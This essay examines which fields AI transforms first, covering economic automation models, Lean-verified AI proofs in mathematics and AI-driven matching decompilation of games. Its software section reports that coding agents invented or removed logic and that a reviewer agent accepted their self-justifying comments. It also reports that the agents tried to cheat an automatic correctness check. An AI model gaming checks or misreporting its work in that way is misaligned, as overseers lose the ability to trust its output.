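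Frey and Osborne misjudged software even though they had noticed something close to Wei's law. They expected computers to do well where the criteria for success "are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated", which describes a program with good tests. But they thought this mattered because a programmer needs a clear goal, and did not have in mind a model that practises until it passes the tests. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) points out that clear goals did matter, but because they make reinforcement learning easier. To get the order right, Frey and Osborne also needed to know how AI would use this property of a task.

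### The risk of extrapolating from current AI

Erdil sees the same mistake in later forecasts. After 2012, AI became good at classifying and predicting, so economists began to describe it as a way to lower the cost of prediction. When chatbots and image generators arrived, people started to imagine future AI as better versions of them. He reproduces the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images. All of these were major uses of AI by 2025.

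Predictions about which jobs are most exposed to AI have changed with the AI available at the time. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), older indexes suggested that low-paid, repetitive jobs were most at risk, while newer ones point to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

Erdil's criticism also applies to economic forecasts that use these scores. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Roughly, he took the 20% of work that the Eloundou scores implied was exposed and assumed that automating 23% of it would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of all work. Cutting the total cost of that work by 15% raises its productivity by about 18%, which adds around 0.8% to productivity across the whole economy. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but not for ten years of progress,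 because it leaves out every task that AI can't yet do.

He still thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, which is roughly how METR and Epoch AI use it. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he would start from the difficulty of the task, the data available and the cost of getting a training signal. Epoch AI's forecast fits this division fairly well. It was reasonably accurate on software, where there was a trend to extrapolate, but underestimated how soon AI would prove important theorems, where there was no trend.

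Erdil's view of science conflicts with the RL Feasibility Index. Eloundou and colleagues found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models. Erdil thinks such skills should make work more exposed in the long run, because evolution had little time to make people good at scientific reasoning. Physicists score low on the index because few of their results can be checked quickly and cheaply. Erdil's view would gain support if AI took over theoretical physics before bookkeeping.

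The index also depends on the methods of 2026. Its raters had to consider what might be feasible within five years, but they gave physical tasks a zero because the practice environments they had in mind contain only software. Language models have already begun to practise household and industrial jobs with simulated humanoid robots. If that training carries over to real homes and factories, the zero scores, which cover 44% of tasks, will be the first part of the ranking to go out of date.

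## Why faster tasks need not mean a faster field

An occupation gets a high exposure score when AI can help with most of its tasks, but the score doesn't measure how much sooner the work gets finished. That depends largely on how long the tasks AI can't help with take.

Suppose a research project takes a scientist ten weeks, six at a desk and four in a laboratory. AI makes the desk work ten times faster and leaves the laboratory work as it was. The project now takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 weeks, so it is about 2.2 times faster. To put this generally, set the original time to 1 and let AI make a share $s$ of it $k$ times faster. The rest still takes $1 - s$, and the faster part takes $s/k$, so

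$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $k = 10$, this gives 2.2 again. Even if the desk work took no time, the speed-up would be only 1/0.4 = 2.5. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much adding processors can speed up a program.

Laboratory work now takes up 87% of the project. Making the desk work 100 times faster instead of ten would save only another half a week, while doubling the speed of the laboratory work would save two weeks. The maximum overall speedup also rises steeply as AI can speed up more of the work, from 2.5 times at 60% to 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so two fields that both look almost entirely digital can have very different prospects.

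The formula assumes that the same steps still happen, one after another. In a larger group, desk staff and laboratory staff may work on different projects at the same time. Such a group used to finish a project every six weeks, because the desk work was slower, and now finishes one every four weeks, so its output rises only 1.5-fold.

A project can speed up by more than the formula's limit of 2.5 times if scientists can avoid part of the slow step. For example, if AI predicts results well enough for them to skip half the experiments, the project takes 2.6 weeks and is 3.8 times faster. Biologists already use AlphaFold's predictions to choose experiments in roughly this way.

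The order of the steps matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the steps AI carries out tend to come in unbroken runs, which they call chains. When the steps that suit AI are scattered through a job, AI does less of the job, probably because scattered steps need more handovers. Six such steps in a row need one handover back to a person, but the same six steps need six handovers if human work follows each one.

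### Tasks that depend on one another

Doing most of a job's tasks well may not be worth much if one goes wrong. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The name comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer.

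Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to automation in *O-Ring Automation*. They assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together, that the worker has a fixed amount of time, and that a machine does any task it takes over at a given quality. The worker then spends the freed time on the remaining tasks.

Suppose a consultant gathers data, analyses it and presents the results. The quality of each task equals the share of her day she spends on it, and the quality of the whole job is the product of the three. If she divides the day equally, that is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. If a machine gathers the data at a quality of 1/3, no better than she did, she can spend half the day on each of the other tasks. The result is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, which is 2.25 times as good. The whole gain comes from the extra time she has for analysis and presentation.

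Automating one task also changes whether another is worth automating. Before any task was automated, a machine for analysing data would have been worth using at any quality above 4/27, or about 0.15. Once a machine gathers the data, the analysis machine has to reach 0.25, because the consultant can now spend half a day on the analysis herself. If the analysis machine reaches 1/3, she can spend the whole day on her presentation, and the job's quality rises to 1/9, three times its original level.

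With two of her three tasks automated, the consultant produces better work than before, and the task she still does has become more valuable. Someone who only added up task scores would miss this and might conclude that her employer needs a third as many consultants. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure indexes overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

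That conclusion fails for jobs made up of separate tasks. If a clerk handles refunds and address changes, a mistake in one doesn't spoil the other, so adding up the scores is reasonable. It also fails if extra time doesn't improve the remaining task, if the employer cuts the worker's hours instead, or if a machine takes over that task too, so the benefit to workers may not last.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, so adoption can come in jumps even while machines improve smoothly. A field that has barely changed so far could still change quickly.

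### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe a similar dependence between tasks, but with a stricter limit. Ignoring differences in importance between tasks, they combine the output $Y_i$ of each task into total output $Y$ like this:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume it is below 1. Total output then can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if the other tasks produce an infinite amount. In an O-ring model, by contrast, doubling the quality of any one task always doubles the result.

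When $\sigma$ is 1/2, the equation gives the same result as the speed-up formula, with a task's share of costs in place of its share of time. Cognitive labour makes up about a third of the US economy's output, so unlimited amounts of it would multiply total output by 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, a gain of 50%. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) attributes this figure to Jones.

The result depends heavily on $\sigma$. At 0.25, output would rise by only about 14%, but at 0.8 it would be five times as large. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, which is related to substitution between tasks but isn't the same. The right value could also differ between fields.

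Some historical evidence supports the idea of weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private businesses would have missed 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks, because the tasks they didn't do soon limited the gains from making them better at the ones they did. The researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research to determine which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call heroic.

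They then used the model to project economic growth. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

Jones and Tonetti assume that the set of tasks is fixed, that every task is essential, and that people never take a task back from a machine. A better method, such as replacing an ox with a tractor, counts as a cheaper way to do the same task. The model therefore can't represent a field that drops a slow task.

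The slow projections are also wrong if AI can do the remaining tasks much sooner. Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that differing views of weak links explain most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The order in which fields change, though, depends more on where the weak links are than on how much the whole economy gains. At $\sigma = 1/2$, even unlimited output from a field that makes up 2% of the economy would add only about 2% to the total, although the field itself would be unrecognisable.

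### The cost of review

Using AI can add a slow step, because someone may have to check the work before anyone relies on it. Suppose a task takes a person 4 hours and half of AI's attempts at it succeed. A reviewer needs to look at two attempts, on average, to find a good one. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing takes 1 hour per success, a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand. If each review takes 3.5 hours, reviewing takes 7 hours per success, 3 hours more than doing the task by hand.

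If each review takes time $r$ and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average time per success is $r/p$. This assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake, and it leaves out the AI's own time. Slow reviews limit how much a better model can help. With 3.5-hour reviews, each success would take 3.9 hours even if 90% of attempts succeeded. A model that was always right would save only half an hour per task for as long as people felt they had to check its work.

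Easy checks therefore help developers train AI and also let people use what it produces. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* describes an economic model of this second effect from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. They focus on measurability, which is close to verifiability and refers to whether people can reliably check an AI system's output. They argue that AI makes work cheap to produce, but that judging it still takes human time and experience, which limit how much the economy can gain. So far, people have mostly adopted AI where checking is quick, as with summaries, images and code.

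Companies can try to get around the limit by having one AI system check another, but two systems that share the same assumptions may make the same errors. Competition also gives companies a reason to release work without checking it properly. Catalini and his co-authors warn that this could produce a "hollow" economy, in which output surges but quality doesn't keep up. The shortage of reviewers may also get worse, because AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to judge quality.

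How much a field gains from faster production depends on whether checking the results also gets easier. Once the proof assistant Lean has certified a proof, nobody needs to read every line to find out whether it is correct. Code review is harder to avoid because tests miss some faults. Some results don't need review because mistakes in them, such as a wrong refund, cost little. Catalini expects companies to profit from accepting liability for AI's mistakes, but they can do that only if they understand the risks well enough to price them.

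### Knowing what to ask for

Even if checks were free and perfect, people would still have decisions to make. Automatic tests can show that a hotel's booking site cancels a reservation correctly, but the owner has to decide which customers get refunds.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns this into a model of the human effort that AI-assisted work requires. A task consists of $E$ small decisions. A fraction $\nu$ of them are novel, which means that the AI can't reliably guess what the person wants and the person has to specify it. Human effort is then

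$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$ are the average effort per decision of verifying the work, correcting it and dividing it into pieces. Automatic checks can reduce the effort of verifying and correcting, but the person still has to specify the novel decisions. If a booking site involves 1,000 decisions and a tenth of them are novel, the owner has 100 to make. A site twice the size has 200. Better AI lowers the number, but twice the work still needs twice the human effort, until AI can handle the whole task alone.

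Liang admits that this result is "essentially bookkeeping", because he assumes from the start that a constant fraction of decisions needs a person. His simulations illustrate the model without testing it. One broad instruction can settle many decisions, which reduces the effort of specifying them. An AI system that learned during a task would need to ask less and less, and Liang considers this the most likely way for his framework to fail. Models' modest gains at Earthborne Rangers between July and October 2026 suggest that his assumption may already hold less well. A system that chose its own goals would need no instructions, but Liang leaves that case out.

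He puts frontier research in the hardest category for AI, as both novel and hard to check. But novelty in his model is about what people want, which can be very clear even when the solution has to be highly original. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence. Nobody had to explain to Claude what would count as success, and Lean could check the result. The goal is usually less clear when choosing a new question worth answering. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise points out that computers calculate at enormous speed while people still decide which hypothesis to test.

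### What scientists report

A survey of 637 US and UK scientists offers some evidence on whether bottlenecks move in practice. It is part of *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

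In DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), physical experiments and data collection were the most common bottleneck, but only 24% of scientists named them (30% in the physical sciences and engineering). Most scientists are therefore held up mainly by something else.

The study also found that scientists who reported a net time saving from AI saved an average of nearly seven hours a week (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). They were about three quarters of the sample, according to DeepTech, so if the others neither gained nor lost time, the average across all the scientists is closer to five hours. Saving five hours in a 45-hour week makes work about 1.13 times as fast. Scientists put most of the saved time back into research.

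Checking AI's output uses up part of the time it saves. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the share was highest in health and the life sciences. A computer scientist can often test an idea on a computer, but a biologist may have to run an experiment to test a prediction, so checking the AI can mean waiting for laboratory results.

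These are all self-reports, and people estimating the time they saved have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users. A growing backlog could also have other causes, such as a smaller laboratory budget.

Usage logs don't depend on anyone's memory, but they show less about time. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. The logs can't show how long the scientists spent checking answers in the laboratory or against the original sources.

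The value of a longer backlog depends on the quality of its hypotheses, which Codreanu told Gamble the study didn't assess. A laboratory that can test eight ideas a month gains little from a list of 100 if they are no better than the ten it had before. But if AI helps it pick eight that are twice as likely to be right, it makes twice as many discoveries without running more experiments. Agrawal and colleagues account for this kind of gain by treating research productivity as the product of four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing possible solutions and testing them.

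Scientists may also respond to the bottleneck by choosing different questions. Nearly half of those surveyed said AI encouraged them towards safer, more incremental projects, and DeepTech reports that fewer than three in ten had become more willing to take on risky ones. If scientists choose questions mainly because the answers are quick to check, they could publish more papers while their field makes little progress on problems that need slow experiments.

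## Mathematics and theoretical computer science

A mathematician can check a new proof without running an experiment, and a computer can go through a finished argument step by step. Nearly all the literature is online. If AI improves fastest where results are easy to check, it should do very well in mathematics. The same goes for theoretical computer science, where researchers prove theorems about what computers can do efficiently.

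### What a proof assistant guarantees

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, who usually build on Mathlib, a shared library that human experts check carefully. Lean's kernel, a small program at its centre, rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, including steps that a tired human referee might accept without justification.

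Lean can't tell whether a theorem is the one its author meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n \geq 3$$

The statement that no natural numbers satisfy $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but its kernel would reject any attempted proof. Adding a condition that no number meets is a more dangerous mistake, because the statement becomes true but worthless, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

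Anyone who knows Lean can spot the problem in a one-line statement, but the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines to state on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

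The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes doesn't include the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers from an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. By Xena's count, 290 results have Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

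The kernel can also have bugs, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding them. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. One newer checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to.

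A proof can pass a perfect check without anyone understanding it. OpenAI's October papers include a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", according to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The day after the release, people seemed to him to understand almost none of its proofs.

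### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that for any $x$ from 2,657 upwards, the estimate is off by less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

which is about 550 when $x$ is a million. Riemann himself put it in terms of the zeta function, a function that encodes the primes. He conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

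On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he tried to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting. He steered the work to a similar situation in the real problem, and then, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts with a related OpenAI result on 6 October and ends on 16 November. So an expert chose the direction, and the model did much of the hardest mathematics. But his is the only first-hand account, and it doesn't show how far Claude would have got with a less knowledgeable partner.

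People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and nearly all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out. Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians still accepted the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they made sure of four things:

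- *The statement is right.* Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that formal statement well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
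- *The proof is valid.* Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a full check with one independent program took less than 28 minutes.

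Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Brian Conrad had been studying the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". Masullo says it is far from ready. The draft may turn out to be correct, but people have to check it by reading it.

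Understanding Alpöge's proof is taking longer than checking it. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, which reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims but did not fully prove any of them. Three days later, lsernau's *grh-lean* provided a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein's checks also confirmed. It is still long, but it is more than 200 times shorter than the original and short enough for a specialist to study.

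### Matrix multiplication and quantum computers

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about $n^3$ steps for two $n$-by-$n$ grids, so doubling their size takes eight times the work. Researchers spent decades lowering the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the best possible value to be 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim that an AI-generated proof shows the best possible value is exactly 9/4. If the proof is correct, doubling the size of very large grids would take about 4.8 times the work with the best method.

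OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works. The November paper adds that no method can do better. Trying examples can't establish this, because the claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about the limits of quantum computers. For some yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer needs to read exponentially less of the data than an ordinary one, but the known examples rely on data with a special structure. The conjecture implies that such a large advantage is impossible on most random inputs. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence set a research system to work on it, using an Anthropic model that isn't public. The system found a proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's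 *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

### How many problems AI has solved

A few spectacular theorems could be lucky hits, so counting how many problems on a list have been solved is more informative. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

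Counting mentions is objective, but it favours old problems with well-known names, and these are also the ones an AI company gets the most publicity for solving. The success rate on less famous problems seems to be lower. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 results OpenAI released in October came from giving its model about 4,000 major open problems. OpenAI considered 63% of the results full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. The release also had apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models rank by importance, comparing two problems at a time. These lists cover different periods and different companies, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but together they suggest that 32% is too high for mathematics as a whole.

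Even 6% would have been astonishing a year earlier. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result used $100 to $1,000 of computing, excluding what OpenAI spent on the problems its model failed to solve.

djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mostly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's October release at 21%. There was some reason for the suspicion, since The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes two counterexamples AI found in July 2026 alone, one of which refuted a 153-year-old conjecture.

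Benchmark scores rose just as fast. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes between the best models. Epoch AI has another set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of problems whose solutions nobody knows but a program can check.

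### Whether formal checking made the difference

The order of events doesn't fit very well with the simplest explanation, which is that the models used Lean to check whether they were right, both in training and while searching for proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. According to OpenAI's account, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found the solutions, then people used it to write them up as papers, and only afterwards did it translate them into Lean. Most of the October results also had no complete Lean certificate when OpenAI released them.

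Outsiders can't rule out that Lean mattered earlier, during training, because AI companies publish little about how they train their best models. But models can also learn mathematics without Lean, from problems with known answers or even, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment, from a reward model's ratings. The evidence therefore supports a role for easy checking in general better than it supports a role for Lean.

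The figures on counterexamples are some evidence against a strong version of Wei's law. If AI were best at whatever is easiest to check, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results, because a program can often confirm one in seconds, while an expert may need weeks to read an ordinary proof of a general theorem. They don't. Models seem instead to have learned to reason on problems that are easy to check and then applied that skill to problems that aren't. If so, verifiability is a weaker guide to which fields AI will change next.

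We also can't tell from mathematics whether verifiability or one of the other explanations accounts for AI's early success. Mathematics has a large digital literature, and AI companies have focused on it heavily. Erdil predicted that AI would succeed there early because humans evolved abstract reasoning recently. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That may be true, but Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the ability might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

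Lean's effect on the acceptance of proofs is much easier to see. It let mathematicians accept a 17-million-line proof in a day, though no referee could have read it. Journals can take years to check a long argument, so this removes a serious bottleneck. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October papers, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

### What AI hasn't solved

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium" problems. Grigori Perelman solved one in 2003. OpenAI solved another in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. As of late November, people were still waiting for answers on these:

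- *P versus NP*: whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick way to find them.
- *Yang–Mills*: the "mass gap" half of a problem about the mathematics of particle physics.
- *The Hodge conjecture*, about which shapes can be built from simpler algebraic ones.
- *The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture*, about the fractions that solve certain cubic equations, whose graphs mathematicians call elliptic curves.

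OpenAI has published partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures. For each curve, it claims the full Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer formula for almost all members of an infinite family of closely related curves. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese survey of the October papers, notes that these results had no Lean proof.

Elliptic curves also show that easily checked results don't always lead to a theorem. A curve's rank measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is, and finding a curve of large rank is among the tasks in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Each record adds only one more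 example, and nobody has proved whether there is a limit to how large ranks can be.

These problems may well be solved soon. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether mathematics has changed as a field

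By late November, mathematicians were disclosing AI contributions in about half of new papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). These contributions could be anything from finding references to finding the proof, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of the mathematics AI did. Any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can also now check their own papers in Lean, as Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Kevin Buzzard, who introduced Taylor's post, said he probably wouldn't have believed this if somebody had told him in 2024.

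The field now produces far more theorems, but in September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued that its real goal is understanding. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a stand-in for that goal. In *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, Saunders (2026) predicts that other university departments will soon have similar arguments.

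The worry is older than this year's results. In April, *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) had already quoted the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis describes how, after leaving academia, he announced a theorem on a conference slide but never wrote out the proof. He thinks that claiming the result removed the reason for anyone else to write it out. Hundreds of barely readable AI proofs could have the same effect on a much larger scale if mathematicians get credit only for being first.

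Aaronson rejects the more extreme demand that companies leave open problems alone. He argues that nobody has shown how this would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers, that the problems have always been open to anyone, and that a ban would be unenforceable once ordinary subscribers have the same models. He does want human understanding to remain central, so he may disagree with the medallists less than it appears. He also notes that OpenAI released its October results on the advice of a group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

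There are signs that human understanding of AI proofs can catch up. Experts have understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, and the Riemann proof became much shorter in five days. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. If AI proofs often build on human ideas like this, specialists can start reading them from the ideas they already know.

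Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think a careful, coordinated effort to formalise all of mathematics could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, but they fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026).

Mathematicians haven't agreed on who should get credit when AI contributes to a result. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Credit matters most to people starting out, because a doctorate normally requires an original result. Saunders discusses a commentator's claim that nobody can promise a first-year student an original result any more. A university could instead award the degree for explaining a proof that an AI found, but its examiners would first have to agree that explaining a theorem is as much of an achievement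 as proving it.

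## Software engineering

Like mathematicians who use Lean, programmers can have a computer check their work. A *compiler* translates the source code that people write into machine code that a processor can run, and rejects code with certain kinds of mistakes. Tests run the program and compare what it does with what the programmer intended. They guarantee much less than a proof checker because they cover only the cases somebody thought of, but they usually take seconds or minutes and cost almost nothing to repeat. Programmers built these checks for their own use long before anyone wanted to train AI with them.

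Software teams also keep unusually complete records, because most use *version control*, software that stores every change to a program along with its author, its date and usually a note about the reason for it. If a model ruins the code, the team can quickly restore an earlier version and start again. Few other fields meet the premises about checking and records nearly as well.

### Rebuilding games from finished programs

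One kind of software work, matching decompilation, can be checked almost as strictly as a proof in Lean. A company that sells a game usually releases only the machine code, not the source code. *Decompilation* means working backwards from the machine code to source code that people can read and change. Hobbyists do it to run old games on new machines, add features, or find out how the games work. In a *matching* decompilation, the new source code must compile to the same machine code as the original, byte for byte, with the original compiler and settings.

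Decompiling a game of moderate size, which means reconstructing its source code from the finished program, used to take volunteers years. The task suits AI agents because they can check their work against the original game, so nobody has to write tests or decide what counts as correct. An agent can work on one function (a small, self-contained piece of the program) until it matches the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) reports that agents can work this way for hours without supervision.

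*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project to rebuild a 2009 shooter with and without the check. The project started with three agents that rebuilt functions and a fourth that reviewed their work. After a month, they had rebuilt about 80% of the game. It launched, showed its main menu and loaded maps, so Heumann and his collaborators thought the work was good.

The code was very readable, but much of it behaved differently from the original. The agents used wrong data layouts, invented some logic and removed other logic that they considered unnecessary. The original game read its settings directly from memory, and the agents replaced this with a look-up that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewer let such changes through because nobody had defined what "correct" meant. When an agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the comment instead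 of comparing the code with the original.

Heumann then added an automatic pass-or-fail check for each function. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The share that behaves correctly is probably higher, since different machine code can do the same thing, and Heumann says the game is fully playable. He put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them.

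Heumann also changed his models and instructions along the way, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. It is still useful evidence, because the game stayed the same and AI companies' investment in coding can't explain why the first month went so badly. The models could already write code well enough but had no reliable way to detect its errors.

Good records helped too. TechSpot notes that many of this autumn's headline projects, which included GoldenEye 007 and Super Smash Bros. Melee, built on five or six years of work by volunteers. AI has mostly been used to finish the final part of the work, where such projects used to stall. Volunteers also wrote many of the tools that agents now use to take programs apart and compare them.

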